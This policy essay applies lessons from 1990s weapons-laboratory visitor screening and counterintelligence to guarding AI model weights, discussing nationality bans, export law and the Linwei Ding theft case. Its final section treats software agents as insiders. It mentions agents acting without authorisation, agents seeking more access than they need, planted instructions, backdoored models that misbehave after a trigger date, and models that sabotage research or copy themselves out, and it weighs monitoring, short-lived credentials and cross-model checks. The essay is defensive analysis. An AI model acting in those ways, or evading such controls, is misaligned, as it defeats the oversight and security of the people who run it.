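After the Cold War the laboratories did more unclassified research with foreign partners, and the number of foreign visits rose by more than half between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s. There were 6,998 in 1996, according to GAO's *DOE Needs to Improve Controls Over Foreign Visitors to Weapons Laboratories* (1997). The Department of Energy distinguished visits of up to 30 days from assignments, which could last two years or more. Assignees made up over a quarter of the total and worked on the laboratory's own projects, sometimes as its employees.

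The department also kept a list of countries it considered sensitive for reasons such as national security, nuclear proliferation and support for terrorism. Almost 30% of the visitors came from these countries. The list extended beyond adversaries. AIP's *Bill Introduced to Prohibit Visits by Some Scientists to Three DOE Labs* (1999) reported that in May 1998 it included India, Israel and Taiwan as well as China and Russia.

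The background check on a visitor was much less thorough than a clearance investigation. The department sent the visitor's name to agencies such as the CIA and FBI, which searched their files for problems such as ties to a foreign intelligence service. Assignees from sensitive countries needed a completed check before they started. For shorter visits, the laboratories had to submit the names, and the department's counterintelligence staff decided whom to check. The department also had to approve any visit, whatever the visitor's nationality, that involved certain unclassified but sensitive subjects, such as the detection of nuclear explosions.

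### How few visitors the department checked

The department often ignored these rules. For *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1988), GAO reviewed the cases of 181 visitors from communist countries, 176 of whom needed a background check. The department had no background data on 119 of those 176 and had finished only six checks before the visit. GAO found that the department was even less strict about other sensitive countries, such as India, Israel and Pakistan, requiring checks for only 77 of 637 visitors.

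In 1994 the department loosened the rules for Los Alamos and Sandia, which had complained that backlogs forced them to cancel visits. The two laboratories then had to request checks only for visitors who would enter a secure area or discuss a sensitive subject. Livermore did not ask for an exception.

| Laboratory | Share checked | Number checked | All visitors from sensitive countries, 1994–96 |
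|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | 44% | 700 | 1,602 |
| Los Alamos | 5% | 139 | 2,714 |
| Sandia | 5% | 53 | 1,156 |
| All three | 16% | 892 | 5,472 |

Government Executive (1997) reported that the department checked 199 of 1,464 Chinese visitors and 451 of 2,237 Russian visitors. The University of California ran both Livermore and Los Alamos, but the department checked 39% of Chinese visitors at Livermore and 2% at Los Alamos, so the exception seems to have mattered more than who ran the laboratory.

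About 4% of the completed checks found damaging information. If the same rate held for the 4,580 unchecked visitors, roughly 180 of them would have had a similar record. This estimate is crude because the department did not select visitors for checks at random. GAO documented 13 people with suspected intelligence connections who got in unchecked, eight at Los Alamos and five at Sandia. It could not confirm that any of them had harmed American security, and the CIA refused to show it the relevant files.

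Officials rarely turned a visitor away, even when a check raised concerns. They usually admitted the person with stricter escorts, a shorter stay or limits on buildings and topics. The department told GAO that GAO was overstating the value of the checks. That objection is fair if nobody acts on the results, but without a check officials had no warning to act on.

The laboratories were also poor at recognising sensitive subjects, because they left the decision to the host, the employee who had invited the visitor. They identified 72 visits between January 1994 and July 1996 as involving sensitive subjects. GAO examined 167 others and found many that also seemed to involve them, including one by an Indian citizen from a defence-related facility who came to Los Alamos to study compounds of beryllium, a metal used in nuclear weapons. Hosts complained that the department's list of subjects was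 vague and out of date. Export-control officials replied that a host could not know which countries needed which information. In August 1996 Livermore began sending every proposed visit from a sensitive country to an official with experience of nuclear weapons, who found that some needed changes.

### From checks to bans

In 1998, 7,600 foreign scientists visited the weapons laboratories, about 34% of them from sensitive countries. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wanted tighter control but defended the visitor programme, and wrote that some foreign scientists had made contributions so unusual that they were almost irreplaceable. It also found that some foreigners on temporary assignment supervised American staff with clearances.

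Some members of Congress wanted to stop the visits. A Senate bill of April 1999 would have barred citizens of every sensitive country from the three laboratories, but allowed waivers. A House bill, the *Department of Energy Foreign Visitors Program Moratorium Act of 1999*, would have imposed the same ban, also with waivers, until Congress decided otherwise.

The law that passed in October 1999 was milder. U.S. Code's *50 USC 2652* sets out its terms:

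- The energy secretary had to complete a background review before letting a citizen of a sensitive country go beyond the public areas.
- From 4 November 1999, a moratorium kept such people out even if they had passed a review. It would last until at least 3 January 2000.
- It would end only 45 days after the FBI director, the Director of Central Intelligence and the department's counterintelligence chief had each certified that the visitor programme followed the rules and posed no undue risk.
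- The moratorium did not apply to existing employees and assignees who had passed a review, or to joint work on securing nuclear material in the former Soviet Union.
- The secretary could waive it for a person or delegation, but had to justify each waiver to Congress in a monthly report.

Congress also urged the agencies to finish each review within 15 days, since slow checks had led to the 1994 exception. Because of the exemptions, the moratorium mainly affected new arrivals. By 2002 the Commission on Science and Security wanted to give laboratory directors some discretion over whether to screen unclassified visitors in advance.

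Congress has since gone further than it did in 1999. A provision in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the three laboratories starting on 15 April 2025, AIP reported. The energy secretary can grant waivers, and the ban exempts those who are also American citizens or permanent residents. The Biden administration had objected to an earlier version because the laboratories already screened visitors, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors* (2024).

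The ban covers computer access as well as visits. LANSCE's *NDAA*, a notice from a research centre at Los Alamos, warned scientists that the laboratory would withdraw physical and remote access it had already approved. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the defence bill for fiscal year 2026 restricted entry to the department's facilities by nationals of the same four countries, with some exceptions.

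Some senators want to ban Chinese citizens from all 17 of the department's laboratories, most of which do little or no weapons work. In January 2026, eleven senators wrote to the energy secretary, citing about 3,200 Chinese nationals approved to work at the laboratories in fiscal year 2024, according to ANI's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*. In June, two of those senators reported about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 research assignments and 2,100 jobs for fiscal year 2025. Their press release, EIN Presswire's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs*, presents these counts of people with access as evidence of severe vulnerability, but they don't measure theft. In August, RIA Novosti's *СМИ* (2026) relayed an American report of a bill to exclude citizens of five countries, including Cuba, from all 17 laboratories.

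### The profiling dispute

Wen Ho Lee was a naturalised American citizen, so none of the rules on foreign visitors would have applied to him. His case raised the question of whether officials had suspected him because of his ancestry. Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said publicly that ethnicity had been a major factor, but the officials who had led the inquiry denied it. Richardson set up a task force on racial profiling, which reported in January 2000, and appointed an ombudsman to hear complaints.

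Several groups of Asian American academics urged scientists not to apply for jobs at the laboratories. At Livermore, Asian American employees complained of discrimination in pay and promotion, and some sued the University of California. Lee received $1.645 million in a 2006 settlement, $895,000 from the government and $750,000 from five news organisations. But he had claimed that officials leaked private information about him, so the settlement did not establish discrimination against him.

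The effect on recruitment is much less well documented than the resentment. Laboratory managers said at the time that fewer Asian scientists were applying, and the Hamre commission found that relations between scientists and security staff had been badly damaged. These are impressions, though from people in a position to know. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of applications, accepted offers and departures before and after 1999, ideally alongside those at similar laboratories that had no scandal. A fall in applications would not by itself show that fear of profiling was the cause, because the laboratories were also introducing polygraphs and competing with a booming technology industry.

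Even a small effect would have mattered, because the laboratories depended on an increasingly foreign pool of scientists. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board noted that non-citizens earned 40% of American doctorates in science and engineering in 1995, up from 27% ten years earlier.

### How many AI researchers come from abroad

AI companies probably depend on foreign talent even more than the weapons laboratories do, but the available figures for the two aren't directly comparable. The Paulson Institute's MacroPolo project studied researchers whose papers were accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among those working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, because some of these researchers have become American citizens. The sample also includes university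 researchers and excludes company staff who don't publish.

The National Foundation for American Policy, which favours more immigration, found in 2023 that 28 of 43 leading American AI companies (65%) had at least one immigrant founder. It also reported that international students made up about 70% of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields. The first figure does not distinguish foreign nationals from immigrants who have become US citizens, and many of the students never join a frontier developer.

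The most important number here is how many foreign nationals can copy a frontier model's weights, and no public figure exists. A developer could find its own number within days by comparing its access lists with its employment records. A rule about foreign nationals with this access might affect five people or fifty.

### When showing someone technology counts as an export

When a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, American export law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. For example, if an Indian citizen on a work visa reads controlled source code on a colleague's screen, the company needs a licence if it would need one to send that code to India. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or refugees, and the law exempts published information and most basic research meant for publication.

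Model weights no longer fall under this rule, because the government took them off the list of controlled technology in November 2026. That month's new restrictions apply instead to chip suppliers, which will need permission to sell to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) also described the purpose as limiting China's use of American chips to train models.

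A foreign researcher in the United States can therefore generally work with a developer's weights without an export licence. The company still has to check whether she will see other controlled material, such as certain chip designs or data from a defence contract. Officials could also send the company a letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. But they partly exempted Anthropic's foreign employees after two weeks, which suggests that excluding a company's existing staff was hard to sustain.

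### Why a company cannot simply hire only citizens

The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers from rejecting someone because of citizenship status. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents. Even an employer that fears espionage may require citizenship only if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, or if the attorney general decides it is essential.

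People on temporary work visas do not have this protection, and a company may decline to sponsor visas altogether. It takes a greater legal risk if it sponsors Canadians but rejects every Chinese applicant, because the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination based on national origin.

An employer that cites export rules to restrict non-citizens can still be sued for discrimination. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export checks had placed unnecessary demands on non-citizen workers. The department sued SpaceX the same year, alleging that it had wrongly told refugees and people with asylum that export law prevented it from hiring them. SpaceX denied wrongdoing, and the department dropped the case in 2025. A developer that handles controlled technology should offer the job first and then, if necessary, apply for an export licence or assign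 the person to work that doesn't need one.

### Three ways to limit access

A developer or government could exclude people from certain countries, restrict who can hold the few jobs with direct access to model weights, or impose the same technical limits on everyone. The main difference between these options is who could still steal the weights.

| Design | Coercion through relatives abroad | Recruitment of citizens | Loss of talent to rival countries |
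|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude chosen nationalities | Removes some of the people exposed to it, but no citizens or permanent residents | No protection | Severe, because it ends or prevents employment |
| Restrict the few posts with direct access to weights | Leaves fewer people worth coercing, and the company can discuss the risk with each | Protects equally if citizens face the same checks | Small, if other staff can still do their research |
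| Same technical limits for everyone | A coerced employee cannot copy the weights alone | Protects equally | Small, though the limits slow everyone's work |

The best argument for restricting access by nationality is the risk of coercion. The senators who want a wider ban point out that Chinese law requires citizens to help the intelligence services, and that Beijing intimidates people overseas. A background check can confirm that an engineer is honest today, but it cannot predict how he will respond if officials threaten his parents next year. Yet the 2025 law exempts permanent residents and naturalised citizens, whose parents may be just as exposed to such threats. Exclusion therefore uses citizenship as a proxy for the real danger, a foreign government's power over people the employee loves.

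Technical controls reduce what a foreign intelligence service can gain by threatening an employee's family. If copying weights takes two people and a guarded room, threatening one engineer's parents will not get the service the weights. The service may still try, because it does not know how good the controls are or because it wants the engineer to describe a training method. The company should give employees a confidential way to report pressure and promise not to fire them for reporting it, since fear of dismissal would give them a reason to stay silent.

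Excluding foreign nationals does not prevent spying by citizens. Theodore Hall, who was born in New York, passed bomb secrets from wartime Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. A ban on nationals of the usual adversaries would also not have kept out the OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026, who is a Saudi national. But nationality can be informative. The Google engineer accused of copying the company's AI secrets was a Chinese citizen, and prosecutors said he was secretly working with companies in China.

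Suppose 1,000 employees can copy the weights and 100 of them come from countries that a ban would cover. Suppose also that nationality predicts theft quite well, so that each of those 100 has a 5 in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal, compared with 1 in 1,000 for each of the others.

| Policy | People who can copy the weights | Expected number of willing thieves |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 1.4 |
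| Exclude the 100 | 900 | 0.9 |
| Limit access to 50 people with the same mix of nationalities | 50 | 0.07 |
| Limit access to 50 people, then exclude the five from the listed countries | 45 | 0.045 |

Limiting access to 50 people reduces the risk of theft far more than a ban on foreign nationals that excludes a tenth of the workforce. For the ban to reduce the risk as much, the excluded group would have to be more than 170 times as likely to steal as everyone else. Foreign intelligence services would concentrate on whoever kept access under either policy, but they would target each member of a group of 50 more heavily, which would reduce the advantage of the 50-person limit.

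Technical limits do less to protect ideas, so excluding foreign nationals has some advantage there. It would keep a new training method from some people who might pass it on. But it would also prevent those people from contributing their own ideas, and could send them to a rival laboratory with what they already know.

### Tighter rules and easier immigration

The case for tighter rules is strongest for a small number of jobs. A government that regards a model as a military asset could reasonably insist that only citizens and permanent residents hold its decryption keys. This would cause little disruption, since a company would need to fill only a few dozen such jobs and could move ineligible staff to other work. The rule should allow waivers for individuals. A 2025 Senate bill on the national laboratories would let the energy secretary admit someone from a country covered by its restrictions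 after certifying that the benefits outweigh the risks (U.S. Congress).

The senators also argue that the Energy Department cannot properly vet thousands of applicants. Its record in the 1990s supports them, since the department failed to check most visitors even when its own rules required checks. But the argument also supports reducing the number of people who need vetting, which an AI company can do by restricting access to the weights.

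Supporters of easier immigration cite the Manhattan Project. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the atomic bomb might never have been finished without immigrant scientists such as Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe. But Klaus Fuchs, who betrayed the project, was also a foreigner, a German-born British citizen.

Excluding a talented person can also strengthen a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his American security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist links. After years of partial house arrest, he returned to China in 1955 and led the development of its missiles. The officials who removed him had considered only the risk of letting him stay. One case cannot show how often this happens, and China would presumably have built missiles without him.

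Easier immigration could also reduce the opportunities for coercion. A researcher on a temporary visa usually has to leave the country to renew it, and a trip home gives officials there a chance to approach her. Permanent residents don't need to make that trip, but American law caps the share of green cards that can go to people born in any one country each year, so Chinese and Indian applicants often wait years. Congress could offer faster permanent residence to researchers in sensitive AI jobs who agree to a thorough government investigation, which would give the government a lawful reason to search files that the company cannot see. The researchers' relatives abroad would still be vulnerable to pressure, so the limits on copying weights would still have to apply to these researchers.

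The laboratories' nationality bans would work poorly at private developers. A company generally lacks the legal power to impose them, would lose far more of its staff than the laboratories did, and would still have to guard against everyone who remained. Congress could impose a ban fairly quickly, since the 2025 restrictions took effect about four months after they passed. A narrow citizenship rule for staff with custody of model weights would be easier to justify, and a company could adopt one as soon as a law or government contract required it.

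Better control of visitors would transfer well. AI developers also have people who come and go, such as contractors, interns and outside evaluators, and the reported misuse of a contractor's access to Mythos Preview shows that their access needs monitoring. Within weeks, a developer could register them all, set an end date for each person's access, and have someone other than the host decide what they may see. Following Livermore's example, that person should understand the technology well enough to recognise a sensitive subject. The same rules should apply to US citizens and foreign nationals.

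## Counterintelligence, monitoring and software agents as insiders

Background checks and visitor rules mainly screen people when they arrive. But *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) points out that most known insiders turned against their employers after joining, so an employer has to keep monitoring people it already trusts. The weapons laboratories' main attempt to do this began with a presidential directive in 1998. A private developer can copy much of what the directive set up, but it lacks the government's intelligence files. It also has to monitor AI agents, which the laboratories of the 1990s did not have.

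### The directive of 1998

By the summer of 1997, senior officials in Washington had concluded that the Department of Energy's counterintelligence programme was in serious trouble. An interagency board reviewed the programme and reported in September that studies had documented its problems for at least ten years, and that the department had acted on few of their recommendations. Some officials wanted the president to order reform because they feared, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, that "if the Secretary spoke, the bureaucracy wouldn't listen".

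President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 61 (PDD-61) in February 1998. Its main provisions were:

- The department had to set up a separate Office of Counterintelligence that reported to the energy secretary.
- A senior FBI executive would run the office, with direct access to the secretary, the FBI director and the Director of Central Intelligence.
- Counterintelligence officers at each laboratory could go straight to its director, and also reported to the new office.
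- The department had to write counterintelligence goals, and ways of measuring them, into the laboratories' contracts.
- The office would inspect the whole programme every year.

Giving the laboratory officers two superiors had a purpose, although it looks like the kind of arrangement that had confused Sandia. Officers might hesitate to investigate a prized scientist if they answered only to the laboratory's director, and they might never hear the laboratory's gossip if they answered only to Washington.

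The directive's published summary contains no rule about reporting foreign contacts. Richardson added one in 1999, requiring all department employees to report any substantive contact with people from sensitive countries. He also told staff to inform clearance officials of anything that might affect someone's clearance, even if it was not a crime. By June 1999 the department had reportedly placed experienced counterintelligence officers at the weapons laboratories.

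The directive gave the secretary 120 days to report what he had done. The new counterintelligence chief started on 1 April 1998 and finished his initial study on 1 July, the day after Energy Secretary Federico Peña resigned. Peña's successor, Richardson, took office seven weeks later and sent the White House an action plan in November, nine months after Clinton signed the directive. The change of secretary explains part of the delay, but the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board still found the delay unacceptable.

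Some laboratory staff obeyed new orders only in the narrowest sense. One laboratory, required to monitor its outgoing e-mail for security lapses, checked the messages but not the attachments, where a thief would put a weapon design. Foreign nationals living off site could still dial in to another laboratory's unclassified network without being monitored. The Hamre commission found in 2002 that relations between scientists and security staff were poor. This was a further handicap, because a counterintelligence office depends on colleagues telling it what they notice.

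A developer could quickly create a similar office by hiring a former FBI agent to run it, putting an officer in each large research group, and arranging a contact at the nearest FBI office. The laboratories' experience suggests that it would be harder to get people to use the office and act on what it finds.

### The Google engineer

A software engineer named Linwei Ding began copying Google's files in May 2022. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, Google at the time had guards, cameras at most entrances, badge checks, and a data-loss prevention system that monitored and logged certain data transfers.

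Ding had worked since 2019 on software for the data centres where Google trains AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's expanded 2025 charges, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account over almost a year. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reported that the files described Google's AI chips, a custom networking component, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. They covered how to train and run models, and did not contain the weights of any model.

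Meanwhile, one Chinese start-up offered him the post of chief technology officer and he founded another in 2023, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reported that he was in China from October 2022 to March 2023. During a later trip in December 2023, another employee repeatedly scanned his badge at a Google entrance in the United States, so that he appeared to be at work.

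Ding resigned on 26 December 2023. Three days later, Google officials learned that he had presented himself as the head of a Chinese company at an investor conference in Beijing. They reviewed camera footage, suspended his access and searched his network history, where they found the uploads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). By then 19 months had passed since the first upload and almost eight since the last in the series. Google had recorded the evidence, but nobody recognised it as theft until information from outside the company prompted a search.

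A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, followed by two years of supervised release.

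The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four other Chinese firms. One of those four, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, denied investing in Ding's company, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

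The Ding case shows how hard economic espionage can be to prove, so a developer can't rely on the threat of a long sentence to deter its staff. Ding's sentence was only a few months longer than the 278 days Wen Ho Lee spent in detention. Screening by nationality might not have helped either, because the current ban at the weapons laboratories exempts US permanent residents, and Ding, a Chinese citizen, became one in 2021.

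Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort" at sentencing. But in his August ruling he had described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The August description is more worrying for a security team, because a trained spy would presumably have been harder to catch.

### From a log entry to a suspended account

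Monitoring starts with a log that records who opened, copied or moved a file, when, and from which computer. The *Issue Brief* on basic security practices for AI developers from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends logging what staff do and using tools that detect unusual activity. The company should keep the log where the people it covers cannot edit it, because otherwise an administrator could copy the weights and then delete the record.

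Software then searches the log for patterns that should trigger an alert. Ding's 1,000 files over 346 days averaged about three a day. A rule that flagged only more than 50 uploads in a day might never have caught him, while one that added up each person's uploads over 90 days would have counted about 260. Comparing different records also helps. If an employee's badge opens a door in California while their laptop connects from Beijing, someone should call the employee to check why.

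Such alerts protect weights better than they protect ideas. Someone who stole a 2-terabyte model over the same 346 days would still have to move almost 6 gigabytes a day, and few employees have a legitimate reason to move any part of that file. Engineers open and copy design documents all the time, so a rule strict enough to catch someone like Ding would also flag many of his colleagues.

An alert is useful only if someone can act on it, so the company needs a small team that can suspend any account within minutes, at any hour, without asking the employee's manager. The team should be able to restore access just as quickly, because most alerts will have innocent explanations.

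The team also needs to agree in advance with the FBI on who decides when a suspected spy loses access. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described a conflict between prosecutors, who may want the suspect to stay in place while they gather evidence, and security officials, who want to cut off access at once. It found no regular process for resolving this conflict. A developer should keep the right to remove access to weights immediately, because an investigation can recover if the suspect becomes wary, but a copied model cannot be recalled. The developer could still leave the suspect's e-mail account active at the FBI's request.

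The suspect in the W-88 case signed waivers in 1995 that authorised officials to monitor his work computers. The FBI did not learn about them until years later, and in the meantime one of its lawyers advised that monitoring would need authorisation under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Companies often ask staff to consent to monitoring when they join, and their security teams should be able to find that consent when they need it.

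The company can require approval for the most dangerous actions. The Frontier Model Forum calls this quorum-based access, in which at least two administrators must cooperate. To export a set of weights, for example, one custodian would state the destination and reason, a second from another team would check them, and the system would release the file only after both had signed. This works if such requests are rare, because a custodian who approves 50 a day will soon stop reading them. Two-person approval would not have stopped Ding, because a company can hardly demand two signatures every time an engineer opens a design document.

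The last step comes when someone leaves. The Department of Energy once took 11 months to remove a dead employee from its lists of people with access to classified documents, according to Nextgov's *Cybersecurity holes persist at DOE labs, study finds*. A company can link its personnel records to its access system so that a resignation ends sensitive access the same day and starts a search of the person's recent activity. In Ding's case, that search would have come only three days sooner than the one Google made. A yearly search of past activity, at least for people with sensitive access, could have found his uploads by mid-2023.

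Employees may reasonably object to this monitoring, because a system that detects leaks to China can also identify someone who tells a regulator about a safety problem. It would be fairer, and cheaper, to monitor access to weights and secret designs closely and leave most private messages alone. The company should also let staff report safety concerns through a channel that the security team can't search. If staff come to see the team as management's informers, they will stop telling it about colleagues who worry them.

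### What only the government knows

A developer can run most of these controls itself, and needs the government mainly for what happens outside the company.

| Task | What a company can do alone | What it needs from the government |
|---|---|---|
| Record access | Log every use of weights and secret files | Nothing |
| Notice suspicious behaviour | Compare logs with each person's job, travel and badge records | Warnings about foreign services' methods and front companies |
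| Check foreign contacts | Require staff to report them | Advice on whether a contact works for an intelligence service |
| Stop a suspect | Suspend accounts and recover laptops | Search warrants, phone taps and arrests |
| Approve sensitive actions | Require two people's consent | Nothing |
| Handle departures | Remove access and review recent activity | Investigation of what the person does afterwards |

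Cooperation after a theft already works reasonably well. Google referred Ding to law enforcement, and the FBI obtained a warrant to search his home within weeks of his resignation. Warnings before a theft are harder to arrange. Under PDD-61, the department received a report in November 1998 on which of its secrets foreign intelligence services were seeking. According to Mint, prosecutors said Ding was attending investor meetings for a Chinese start-up at the end of 2022. If an agency had learned of this at the time, a one-line warning could have prompted Google to search his history about a year earlier than it did, while he was still uploading files.

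American agencies have some channels for sharing intelligence with AI developers. The National Security Agency set up an AI Security Center in 2023, and the federal cybersecurity agency published a playbook in January 2025 for voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents. The partnerships that the White House ordered in June 2026 may add more channels. Outsiders cannot judge how well these channels work, because it is mostly secret how much useful intelligence reaches developers through them.

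The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance among the improvements they considered, behind only a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI. They ranked it sixth for cost-effectiveness. The agenda calls for agencies to share classified intelligence with developers, and for dedicated channels through which companies can report incidents and warn each other.

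Government agencies and AI companies both have reasons to withhold security information from each other. An agency that warns a company about a recruiter may reveal how it found him, and the company may have nobody with the clearance to read the warning. A company that reports a break-in may attract regulators, lawsuits and bad publicity. Agencies could leave the source out of a warning and send only what the company needs, such as a name to check or an internet address to block. Companies might report more if Congress limited how regulators could use a prompt report, though this protection should not cover a company that ignored a known fault.

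Most of the laboratories' counterintelligence system would therefore transfer well. A developer could appoint a counterintelligence chief and start searching old logs within weeks. It would probably need a few months to build good alerts, staff a team around the clock and require two approvals for exporting model weights. Regular warnings from intelligence agencies would take longer to arrange, because they depend on clearances and on officials' willingness to share information.

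### Insiders that are not people

The laboratories designed their controls for people, but software agents now do much of the work at an AI developer. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, such as writing code, running experiments and moving files. It often holds credentials, the passwords or digital keys that open other systems. Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at once. Agents have already acted without authorisation, in the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

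Martin, a former head of the British government's protective security agency, and Mercer, who studies AI agents at the Alan Turing Institute, define an insider as someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They argue that this definition applies equally well to AI systems. An agent might do harm because of its training, because a spy has planted instructions in a document it reads, or because it finds a harmful way of reaching an ordinary goal. The security team can revoke the agent's access without first settling whether it meant harm.

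Giving people only the access they need is a practice that would also work well for software agents. Employees often accumulate access as they change jobs because nobody cancels their old permissions, and Martin and Mercer warn that agents could do the same. An agent might also persuade a manager that it can't finish a task without more access. A developer can give each agent its own credentials, limited to one task and valid for a few hours. This would be much harder to do with employees, who would have to request new credentials throughout the day.

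Probation should carry over in part. A company can start a new model on work that involves no secrets and give it more access as its record improves. It can also test a model thousands of times before trusting it, which no human applicant would accept. But each new version is in effect a new employee, and the last version's good behaviour proves little about it. A model that misbehaves only after a certain date could also pass probation easily, and Martin and Mercer cite experiments in which researchers trained models to behave this way.

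Agents need continuing review even more than people do, but the number of actions to review is daunting. If each of 30,000 agents took one action a minute, together they would take 43.2 million a day. The table shows how much human work the alerts would create if each took ten minutes to check.

| Share of actions that raise an alert | Alerts a day | Reviewers needed, at eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|
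| 1 in 10,000 | 4,320 | 90 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 432 | 9 |

Other models will have to do most of the checking on software agents. Martin and Mercer suggest using models from several suppliers to check each other's work, much as colleagues notice when someone behaves oddly. Supplier choice also matters for two-person approval. Two copies of the same model are not independent custodians, because an instruction that deceives one will probably deceive the other. Any export of weights should require at least one human signature.

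A company can suspend an AI agent on slighter suspicion than it could an employee without being unfair to anyone, because the agent has no salary or reputation to lose. But if an agent misbehaves because of a flaw in its training, every copy of that model has the same flaw. The company might then have to suspend thousands of agents at once, which would greatly disrupt its work, so it should keep an older model ready to take over essential tasks.

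The laboratories relied heavily on their scientists' patriotism, and loyalty would be a weaker safeguard at a private AI developer. A developer can hope that its staff care about the company or about safety. Martin and Mercer suggest that telling a model it is a happy employee, loyal to its employer, might make some models more trustworthy, but even if it did, someone else could give the model a different instruction. Careful training may produce more dependable behaviour than a sentence in a prompt, but the company would still need evidence from tests and logs before relying on it.

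Deterrence by punishment transfers least well to software agents. Prison and dismissal don't matter to an agent as they do to a person, and a threat to retrain or delete a misbehaving model might only teach it to hide its mistakes. Martin and Mercer would instead aim deterrence at outsiders, by persuading foreign intelligence services and criminals that a company will detect and expose any attempt to manipulate its agents. The company can also make a named employee responsible for each agent's access, which gives that employee a reason to notice when the agent requests too much.

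These ideas have had little testing on agents. Martin and Mercer admit that the evidence about both human and machine insiders is weak. In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues describe models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems as a distinct insider threat. They expect many defences against foreign states to work against such models, but the first version of the draft includes no measures designed specifically for them.

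Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked detailed permission systems for agents third in importance. This ranking warrants a little more caution than the hardware rankings because one of the agenda's authors co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring agents.

A developer can limit what its agents can reach without waiting for better evidence. Within weeks it could list every credential the agents hold, cancel unused ones, and remove the agents' ability to export weights. Giving each agent separate, short-lived credentials would probably take several months, because engineers would have to change many internal systems that now let agents share a password or use an employee's access.
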